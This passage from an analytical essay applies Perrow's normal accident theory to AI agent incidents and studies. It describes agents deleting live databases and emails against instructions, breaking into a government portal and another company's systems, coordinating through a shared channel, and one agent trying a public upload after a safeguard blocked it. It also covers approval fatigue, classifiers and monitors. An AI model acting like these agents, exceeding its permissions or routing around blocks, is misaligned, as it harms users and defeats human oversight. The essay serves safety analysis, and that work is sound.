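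OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it re-examined. In its preliminary tests, the instructions and software from those products cut the tendency to break into infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. The company produced both results itself, after the event. METR's figures have limits too. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse the records, and did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes.

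### The six incidents side by side

| Incident | The agent's authority, and who misjudged it | Interaction that surprised people | Recovery window | What would have stopped the harm | Interactive complexity | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Could change live data; the user expected a freeze to hold | Little beyond the ignored instruction | None before the deletion, but a rollback worked afterwards | Separate development and live databases | Low | Loose |
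| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Could delete email; the user did not know her condition had gone | A large inbox and automatic summarizing | Minutes | Approval enforced by the email tool, or a working remote stop | High | Fairly tight |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Held a token for the whole account; the owner thought it managed web domains | A test task, a stray token and backups stored with the data | 9 seconds for the deletion, days for the data | A narrower token or a delay before deletion | High | Tight |
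| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Reached internal files; neither OpenAI nor the agency knew | A research question led to a break-in | About an hour for the files, 88 days for the open weakness | Live monitoring and limits on outside access | High for the agency, moderate for OpenAI | Tight for the files, loose for the weakness |
| OpenAI's package service, June–July 2026 | Had administrator control; staff saw only part of it | Separate agents cooperated through a shared service | 8 days | Stopping the run after the first alert | High | Loose |
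| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Reached the internet and another company; some staff had seen earlier signs | Impossible tasks, persistent models and a shared channel | 46 days from the first sighting, under 13 hours once inside | Isolating the agents properly, or acting on earlier signs | High | Loose, then tight |

The windows in the table range from seconds to months, varying more than those of the MCAS flights. Even if the PocketOS owner had understood more during the incident, the recovery condition would not have been met, because nobody can read and cancel an unexpected command in nine seconds. At OpenAI, staff had days or weeks and the power to switch everything off.

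### Hidden limits and known permissions

Lemkin and Yue had both given their agents the permission the agents used to do the damage, so a notice that the agents could delete things would have told them nothing new. They overestimated how firmly their instructions restrained the agents. Crane, discussing a Cursor agent that also had a written rule against destructive commands, points out that such rules advise a model but do not enforce anything. This counts as hidden authority because the users misjudged the agents' limits, but better information would have helped only if it had led them to withdraw the permission.

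Concealment mattered most at PocketOS, where the owner did not know about the permission. Crane says that if Railway had told him what the token could do, the agent would have had no token to find. This is hindsight, but it is plausible, because a company that only wants to manage web domains has no reason to keep such a token in a file. Documentation alone might not have been enough, though. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Crane describes that fact as buried.

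In the Medicare portal case, silence caused harm after the agent had finished. At OpenAI, no one seems to have hidden the message board on purpose, but the people who saw it did not convey its significance to those who decided whether evaluations should continue. Something similar happened with Boeing's ten-second simulator result.

Disclosure could also have done less in these OpenAI cases than in the MCAS case. Boeing's engineers had written the rule that set off MCAS and could have printed it in a manual. OpenAI could not have listed in advance the access its agents would obtain, because the agents found some of the weaknesses themselves. It could have disclosed only that they might look for such access, and it had evidence of this from May.

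### Cases that resist classification

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is close to Perrow's definition of a system accident. But the company knew by 5 July that agents in the same evaluation had taken over the package service, and it let the evaluation resume two days later, which counts against classifying the intrusion as a system accident. Ethiopian Airlines 302 seemed closer to a component failure accident than Lion Air 610 for a similar reason.

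Boeing's leaders and the FAA, however, knew the essential facts before the second crash. If OpenAI's account is right, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the agents were cooperating, and nobody had worked out that hundreds of them might attack another company together. On that account, the intrusion was a system accident, because the responsible people had not anticipated the interaction. It was also a failure of management, because staff had seen enough to ask whether the agents might act together.

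How to classify the Medicare breach depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For Services Australia, an intruder exploited a weakness in a public website, which is an expected kind of failure that a human hacker could also have caused. The unexpected part happened at OpenAI, where a question about medical spending led to a break-in. Perrow might have called the breach an incident rather than an accident because the damage was limited. Services Australia rated the impact as low, and the files the agent read contained general Medicare data. By the same standard, Yue's lost emails were also an incident.

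The PocketOS incident was tightly coupled if judged by the deletion or the Saturday bookings, but loosely coupled if judged by the data, because Railway had a copy. Crane did not know about that copy for more than a day. While he waited, he restored the old backup and rebuilt bookings by hand from payment records, calendars and emails, so the slack that Railway's copy provided did not help his customers that morning.

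## Which dimension better predicts AI agent failures

Five of the six agent incidents were interactively complex for at least one person, and their coupling ranged from loose to tight. To learn which property better predicts failure, we would need evidence from many agents and cases where interactive complexity and coupling lead to different predictions.

### What each dimension predicts

Developers add interactive complexity to an agent when they connect more tools, accounts or other agents to it. Five connected parts form 10 pairs that could affect each other, and 20 parts form 190. If complexity predicts failures better than tight coupling does, failures should become more common as developers add connections. Telling people what the agent can do should then reduce failures, because the agent would surprise them less often. Adding a monitor could cause new failures, because the monitor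 could interact with the other parts.

If tight coupling is the better predictor, how fast an agent acts and whether anyone can reverse the result should matter more than the number of connections.

| Change to an agent | Expected if complexity is the better guide | Expected if coupling is the better guide |
|---|---|---|
| More tools or agents | More failures | Little change, unless actions become faster or harder to reverse |
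| Better information for users | Fewer failures | Little change, unless it helps users act in time |
| An added monitor | Some new failures | Smaller losses, if the monitor can stop an action |
| Confirmation, staging or undo | Little change in how often things go wrong | Smaller losses, even for users who understand nothing more |

### Where agent software breaks

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied faults that developers had reported or fixed in 40 public software projects for building or running agents. They filtered the records down to 13,602, partly with a language model, then read a random sample of 385, drawn in proportion to the kinds of project. They sorted the faults into 34 types and counted root causes for 361 of them.

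| Root cause | Faults | Share of 361 |
|---|---|---|
| Components expected data in different formats | 101 | 28.0% |
| An outside software library changed | 79 | 21.9% |
| Components handled the agent's stored state inconsistently | 51 | 14.1% |
| The interface to the language model changed | 42 | 11.6% |
| Information about an error got lost between components | 29 | 8.0% |
| Settings were ambiguous | 15 | 4.2% |
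| An outside service changed | 12 | 3.3% |
| Architectural coupling | 10 | 2.8% |
| Four rarer causes | 22 | 6.1% |

The five most common causes account for 84% of the faults, and nearly all of them arise where components connect. This seems to strongly support the complexity prediction, because an agent with more connections has more places for such faults to occur.

However, most of these faults were visible to developers, and so not complex in Perrow's sense. About 72% of the symptoms that Shah and colleagues counted were data errors, halted programs, unhandled exceptions, or failures to build or install the software. A changed library caused 26 of the 28 installation failures. Perrow would call that interaction linear because it is visible, even if nobody planned it.

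A smaller group of failures fits Perrow's idea of complexity better. In 24 cases the agent behaved oddly, for example by repeating steps or losing track of the conversation, often without crashing. Half of these cases came from inconsistent handling of stored state. Shah and colleagues also found that weak error handling and limited logging could make a simple mistake hard to diagnose.

The 2.8% for architectural coupling is not evidence against tight coupling in Perrow's sense. Shah and colleagues use "coupling" as programmers do, for hidden dependencies between components. In one of their examples, a change to how a program set up its agents broke other parts that relied on the old method. Perrow would count that as complexity. The study also did not measure how long anyone had to recover.

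The sample is also weighted toward frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. They account for 234 of the 385 faults, while only 37 came from finished applications. The sample may also miss serious failures, since a company that loses its database to an agent may never report a bug. Of the 145 developers Shah and colleagues surveyed, 84% said the list covered the faults they had met, though some wanted more on coordination between agents. The study therefore shows where agent software tends to break, but not whether agents with more tools break more often or how much harm the faults do.

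### Connecting agents to one another

Multi-agent systems allow a more direct test. Cemri and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,600 records of these systems running on seven frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), these fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. An earlier version of the study covered five frameworks and 150 tasks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that its researchers tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but neither was enough.

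Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), reach a conclusion close to Perrow's: "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed." But their list of 14 failure modes doesn't yet predict failures, because, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* points out, a practitioner can't tell from a system's architecture alone which ones to expect.

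*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because failures often had several interacting causes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes between old failures that become more or less common when agents are connected and new ones that no single agent could produce. For example, a single agent can misread a file, but only a group of agents can get stuck waiting for each other.

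Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied the connections between agents in a controlled experiment, reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web browsing, financial analysis and programming. They tested 260 configurations, keeping the instructions, tools and computing budget the same.

In an independent team, the agents do not communicate, and the system combines their results. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent checks the others' work first. Independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4, even though independent teams have the fewest connections between agents and no coordinator. A simple count of connections would predict the opposite.

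*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the difference. Suppose each of *n* agents does a separate subtask and fails independently with probability *p*, and one uncaught error spoils the result. The team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The amplification is this probability divided by *p*, and it cannot exceed *n*. If a coordinator catches a share *d* of the errors, the limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*).

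When errors are rare, the ratio of 4.4 to 17.2 corresponds to a coordinator that catches about 74% of them. But under these assumptions, a team would need at least 18 agents to reach 17.2. If the teams Kim and colleagues studied were smaller, then either the agents' errors were not independent or the study's measure differs from the one in the theorem.

The coordinator's check affects both of Perrow's dimensions. It loosens the coupling by putting a buffer between a mistake and its consequences, and it reduces the complexity by letting one part of the system see what all the others are doing. The experiment does not separate these effects. The agents also share a single coordinator, so its errors could mislead the whole team.

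Kim and colleagues found some evidence that more tools make teamwork harder, since teams of agents lost efficiency on tasks with many tools, such as office workflows with 16. They attribute this to splitting a fixed text budget among several agents, which leaves each with too little to handle the tools. This is a shortage of slack rather than an unexpected interaction.

The number of agents did not predict performance well. The best team beat a single agent by 81% in financial analysis, but every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations.

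In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the instructions of a team's first agent and measured what share of the agents had adopted it after each message. In their model, an agent is more likely to adopt an error if several of its neighbours already have. If each neighbour has a 30% chance of passing the error on, three such neighbours create a 66% risk. Above a certain threshold, a single error can spread rapidly through the team. The researchers attribute this spread to the pattern of connections, not to the wording of any one instruction.

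When the agents worked in a chain, the error moved from one to the next in steps. A chain therefore gives a supervisor a chance to intervene between agents, which a densely connected team may not. The pattern of connections affects both how many routes an error can take and how fast it arrives, which makes it hard to measure complexity and coupling separately in a team of agents.

These experiments all measured wrong answers or the spread of errors, not lost data or money, so they are better evidence of how often agents fail than of how much harm follows.

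### Approving, interrupting and undoing

A request for confirmation is a good test of the coupling prediction because it stops the agent and gives the user unlimited time without teaching them anything. Claude Code, a programming agent, used to ask by default before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

A high approval rate could mean that most of the actions were safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

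The agent waited as long as the tester wanted, so tight coupling cannot explain these results. The testers had slack but did not use it. They were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the results count heavily against the prediction that a pause helps people even if their understanding does not improve.

Users push back more when Claude Code shows them a plan, rejecting 39% of plans. A plan describes what the agent is trying to do, while a single command often makes little sense by itself. This would fit the complexity prediction that people do better when they understand more. But a user may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

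Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses an automated classifier to check each action and block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and missed only 6 that they blocked. This fits the coupling prediction, because the buffer protected people without improving their understanding. But the classifier still had to recognise the danger, so someone or something in the system needs to understand the action.

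Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as damage to a live system. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Willison agrees that constant confirmation does not make people safe, but notes that the classifier still lets through 11% of dangerous commands.

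Many users had already removed the pause. About a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Individual users may be coming to see an unsafe practice as normal because they repeat it without a disaster, as Barkett and colleagues describe in organisations.

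Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift with experience from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

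Interruption works only if somebody is watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for over 45 minutes by early January 2026. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People therefore use interruption mostly to steer the agent, and the figures do not measure how well it works as an emergency stop.

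Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions that customers' agents took through its API. It judged that 73% had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent would take one about every 125 actions.

Claude made these judgements one action at a time, which could understate the danger. If an agent deletes a file and later deletes its backup, each step may look reversible on its own. People were also less involved in complicated tasks (67% of actions) than in simple ones (87%). Nobody seems to have published figures on how often people undo what an agent has done, so the case for undo rests mainly on incidents such as the recoveries at Replit and Railway. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, recommend checkpoints before irreversible decisions and ways to return to an earlier safe state,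 but offer no data on either.

### Whether monitors cause new failures

Perrow warned that safety devices add interactions, and AI agents provide some examples. Shah and colleagues found that five of 385 faults were in monitoring code, including one that recorded incorrect database figures. That is a small share, but a faulty monitor can also hide other faults.

Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which auto mode blocked. A safeguard that blocks an action could also lead an agent to try a riskier route, though Anthropic says that Claude usually finds a safer one. To limit the problem, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

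A monitor can also make people too confident. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* warns that developers could make an unreliable system look trustworthy by adding superficial monitoring. But checks prevented far more errors than they caused in both Kim and colleagues' teams and Anthropic's experiment, so the complexity prediction fits the present evidence poorly.

### Frequency and severity

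Complexity may predict how often agents fail and coupling how much harm the failures do, which would reconcile these results. Some of the evidence fits this explanation, since faults cluster where components meet, most faults are minor, and a mistake would do the most harm in the few irreversible actions.

But the division doesn't hold up well. Expected harm is the product of three things:

expected harm = number of faults × share that get past the safeguards × average loss from each

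Complexity mostly raises the number of faults, and tight coupling mostly raises the average loss. Both affect the share of faults that get past the safeguards, because people fail to stop a fault when they don't understand it or don't have time to act. The number of harmful events therefore depends on both dimensions.

In Anthropic's flagged sessions, harmful actions were less common in auto mode at every level of severity examined. Auto mode is a buffer, so under the simple division it should have made these actions milder but not rarer. Kim and colleagues' coordinator also reduced the number of errors that reached the final result.

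Complexity can also make a loss larger. It did at PocketOS, where the backups shared a volume with the database, and at OpenAI, where staff misread the first alert about the package service.

Coupling still seems to predict lasting harm better than complexity does, because an undo or an automatic block can work even if the user never learns what went wrong. Complexity better predicts where faults begin. But a pause helps only if a person or a program can recognise the danger during it, so anyone who considers coupling alone will trust confirmation requests too much.

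### The theory's own record

Perrow's theory has not predicted accidents well in the industries he designed it for. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) compared his chart with the accident record. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant, but no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, and airliners crash very rarely. Mining is much lower on the chart and has always been dangerous.

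Another of their examples is less convincing. They note that Perrow classifies manufacturing as low on both dimensions even though oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents, but he charts chemical plants separately, as complex and tightly coupled.

They give two reasons for the mismatch. First, Perrow's chart covers how likely an accident is, but not how much harm the system could do to people. A bakery and a refinery both transform materials, but only the refinery handles large amounts of energy or poison. Second, he gives each industry a single position, although engineers can design two plants for the same job with very different amounts of slack. They think air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide spacing between aircraft.

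Their more basic objection is that Perrow defines his terms too vaguely to measure. Engineers distinguish several kinds of coupling, including coupling in time, control and data, and several kinds of complexity, while Perrow offers a list of features and many examples. He admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some positions on the chart from a rough idea of how often each industry had system accidents. The chart would then be partly based on the accident rates it is meant to predict, and he saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity".

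Defenders of the theory can reply that it concerns system accidents, which Perrow thought were a small minority even in nuclear plants, so a low overall accident rate does not refute it. In the same footnote, Perrow also proposed, as a remedy, testing the scheme on systems he had not used, with more rigorous concepts and better data. AI agents are such systems. Even Leveson and colleagues regard the identification of complexity and coupling as a substantial contribution, though they want analysts to apply the terms to the features of a particular design instead of to an industry.

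High reliability theorists offer a different reply to Perrow. They study organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, and attribute their safety to training, attention to small failures and respect for expertise. Leveson and colleagues think these theorists make the same mistake as Perrow, because most of the systems they studied were not tightly coupled.

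### Earlier uses of the theory for AI

Researchers applied these ideas to AI before agents were common. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argued that in risky uses the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. His summary of Perrow mentions complexity and feedback loops but not coupling. Also in 2018, Matthijs Maas used Perrow's theory to explain why AI might be prone to normal accidents. According to the summary of his argument in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), the sources of danger include opacity, fast interactions, competing objectives and races between developers. Opacity corresponds to complexity and fast interactions to coupling, while the other two concern the pressure on organisations.

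*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) expresses the hope that researchers might someday turn such theories into quantitative principles for delegating work to AI. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) tried something close to this in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. They asked analysts to score an AI component from 1 to 5 on both coupling and complexity. They used coarser categories for overall coupling because they thought finer ones would be arbitrary, and they called the difference between linear and complex interactions "ultimately subjective".

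Williams and Yampolskiy define coupling by the number and strength of a component's connections, which is close to the programmers' meaning. They cover time separately, in four indicators of whether people can step in: the delay before the AI's output takes effect, how observable the system is, how often people check it, and how easily they can correct it. Delay and correctability are close to Perrow's slack, while observability belongs with complexity. For agents, these indicators are more useful than the two scores, because an analyst can measure a delay in seconds or count how often someone looks at a log.

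*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts Perrow's account as a starting point, but adds that applying it to a particular AI deployment requires describing the relevant interactions, and that containing a large neural network is not enough reason to call an agent complex.

### Two sets of safeguards for one coding agent

Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent to fix bugs. The agent reads customers' bug reports, edits the code, runs commands, and can publish changes to the live site. It also has a token that works on both the test database and the live one.

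An analyst who sees interactive complexity as the main danger would look for surprising combinations, such as the agent mistaking live data for test data or following instructions a stranger hid in a bug report. This analyst would replace the token with one that works only on the test copy, stop the agent from contacting outside websites, remove tools it does not need, and have it show a plan before it starts.

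An analyst who sees tight coupling as the main danger would look for actions that take effect at once. They would hold every deletion for 48 hours, store backups elsewhere, release each change to 1% of customers first, and add an automatic check that can block a command.

Some of these measures conflict. If the shop delays deletions, a record the agent has deleted may still appear in the database, and the agent may try to remove it another way. This kind of inconsistent state was the third most common root cause in Shah and colleagues' sample. Extra backups also create more copies of customers' data that somebody could steal. The complexity analyst might therefore object to safeguards that the coupling analyst considers essential.

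A rough calculation helps to choose between them. Suppose that agents across many such shops attempt 2,000 dangerous commands a year, half of which would delete live data and half send secrets to outsiders. The table uses the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment. It assumes that these rates apply equally to both kinds of command and that a 48-hour hold lets staff reverse nine deletions in ten.

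| Safeguard | Permanent deletions | Leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each command | 864 | 864 | 1,728 |
| A person approves, and deletions wait 48 hours | 86 | 864 | 950 |
| An automatic check | 110 | 110 | 220 |
| An automatic check, and deletions wait 48 hours | 11 | 110 | 121 |

The delay prevents most of the permanent deletions but none of the leaks, because nobody can recall a secret once an outsider has read it. Blocking access to outside websites would stop the leaks that depend on it, whether or not the check recognises them. The shop should therefore follow the complexity analyst on leaks, by cutting off access before the agent starts, and the coupling analyst on deletions, by making them slow and reversible. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, though its experiment suggests that they will do this well only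 if the agent rarely asks them to.
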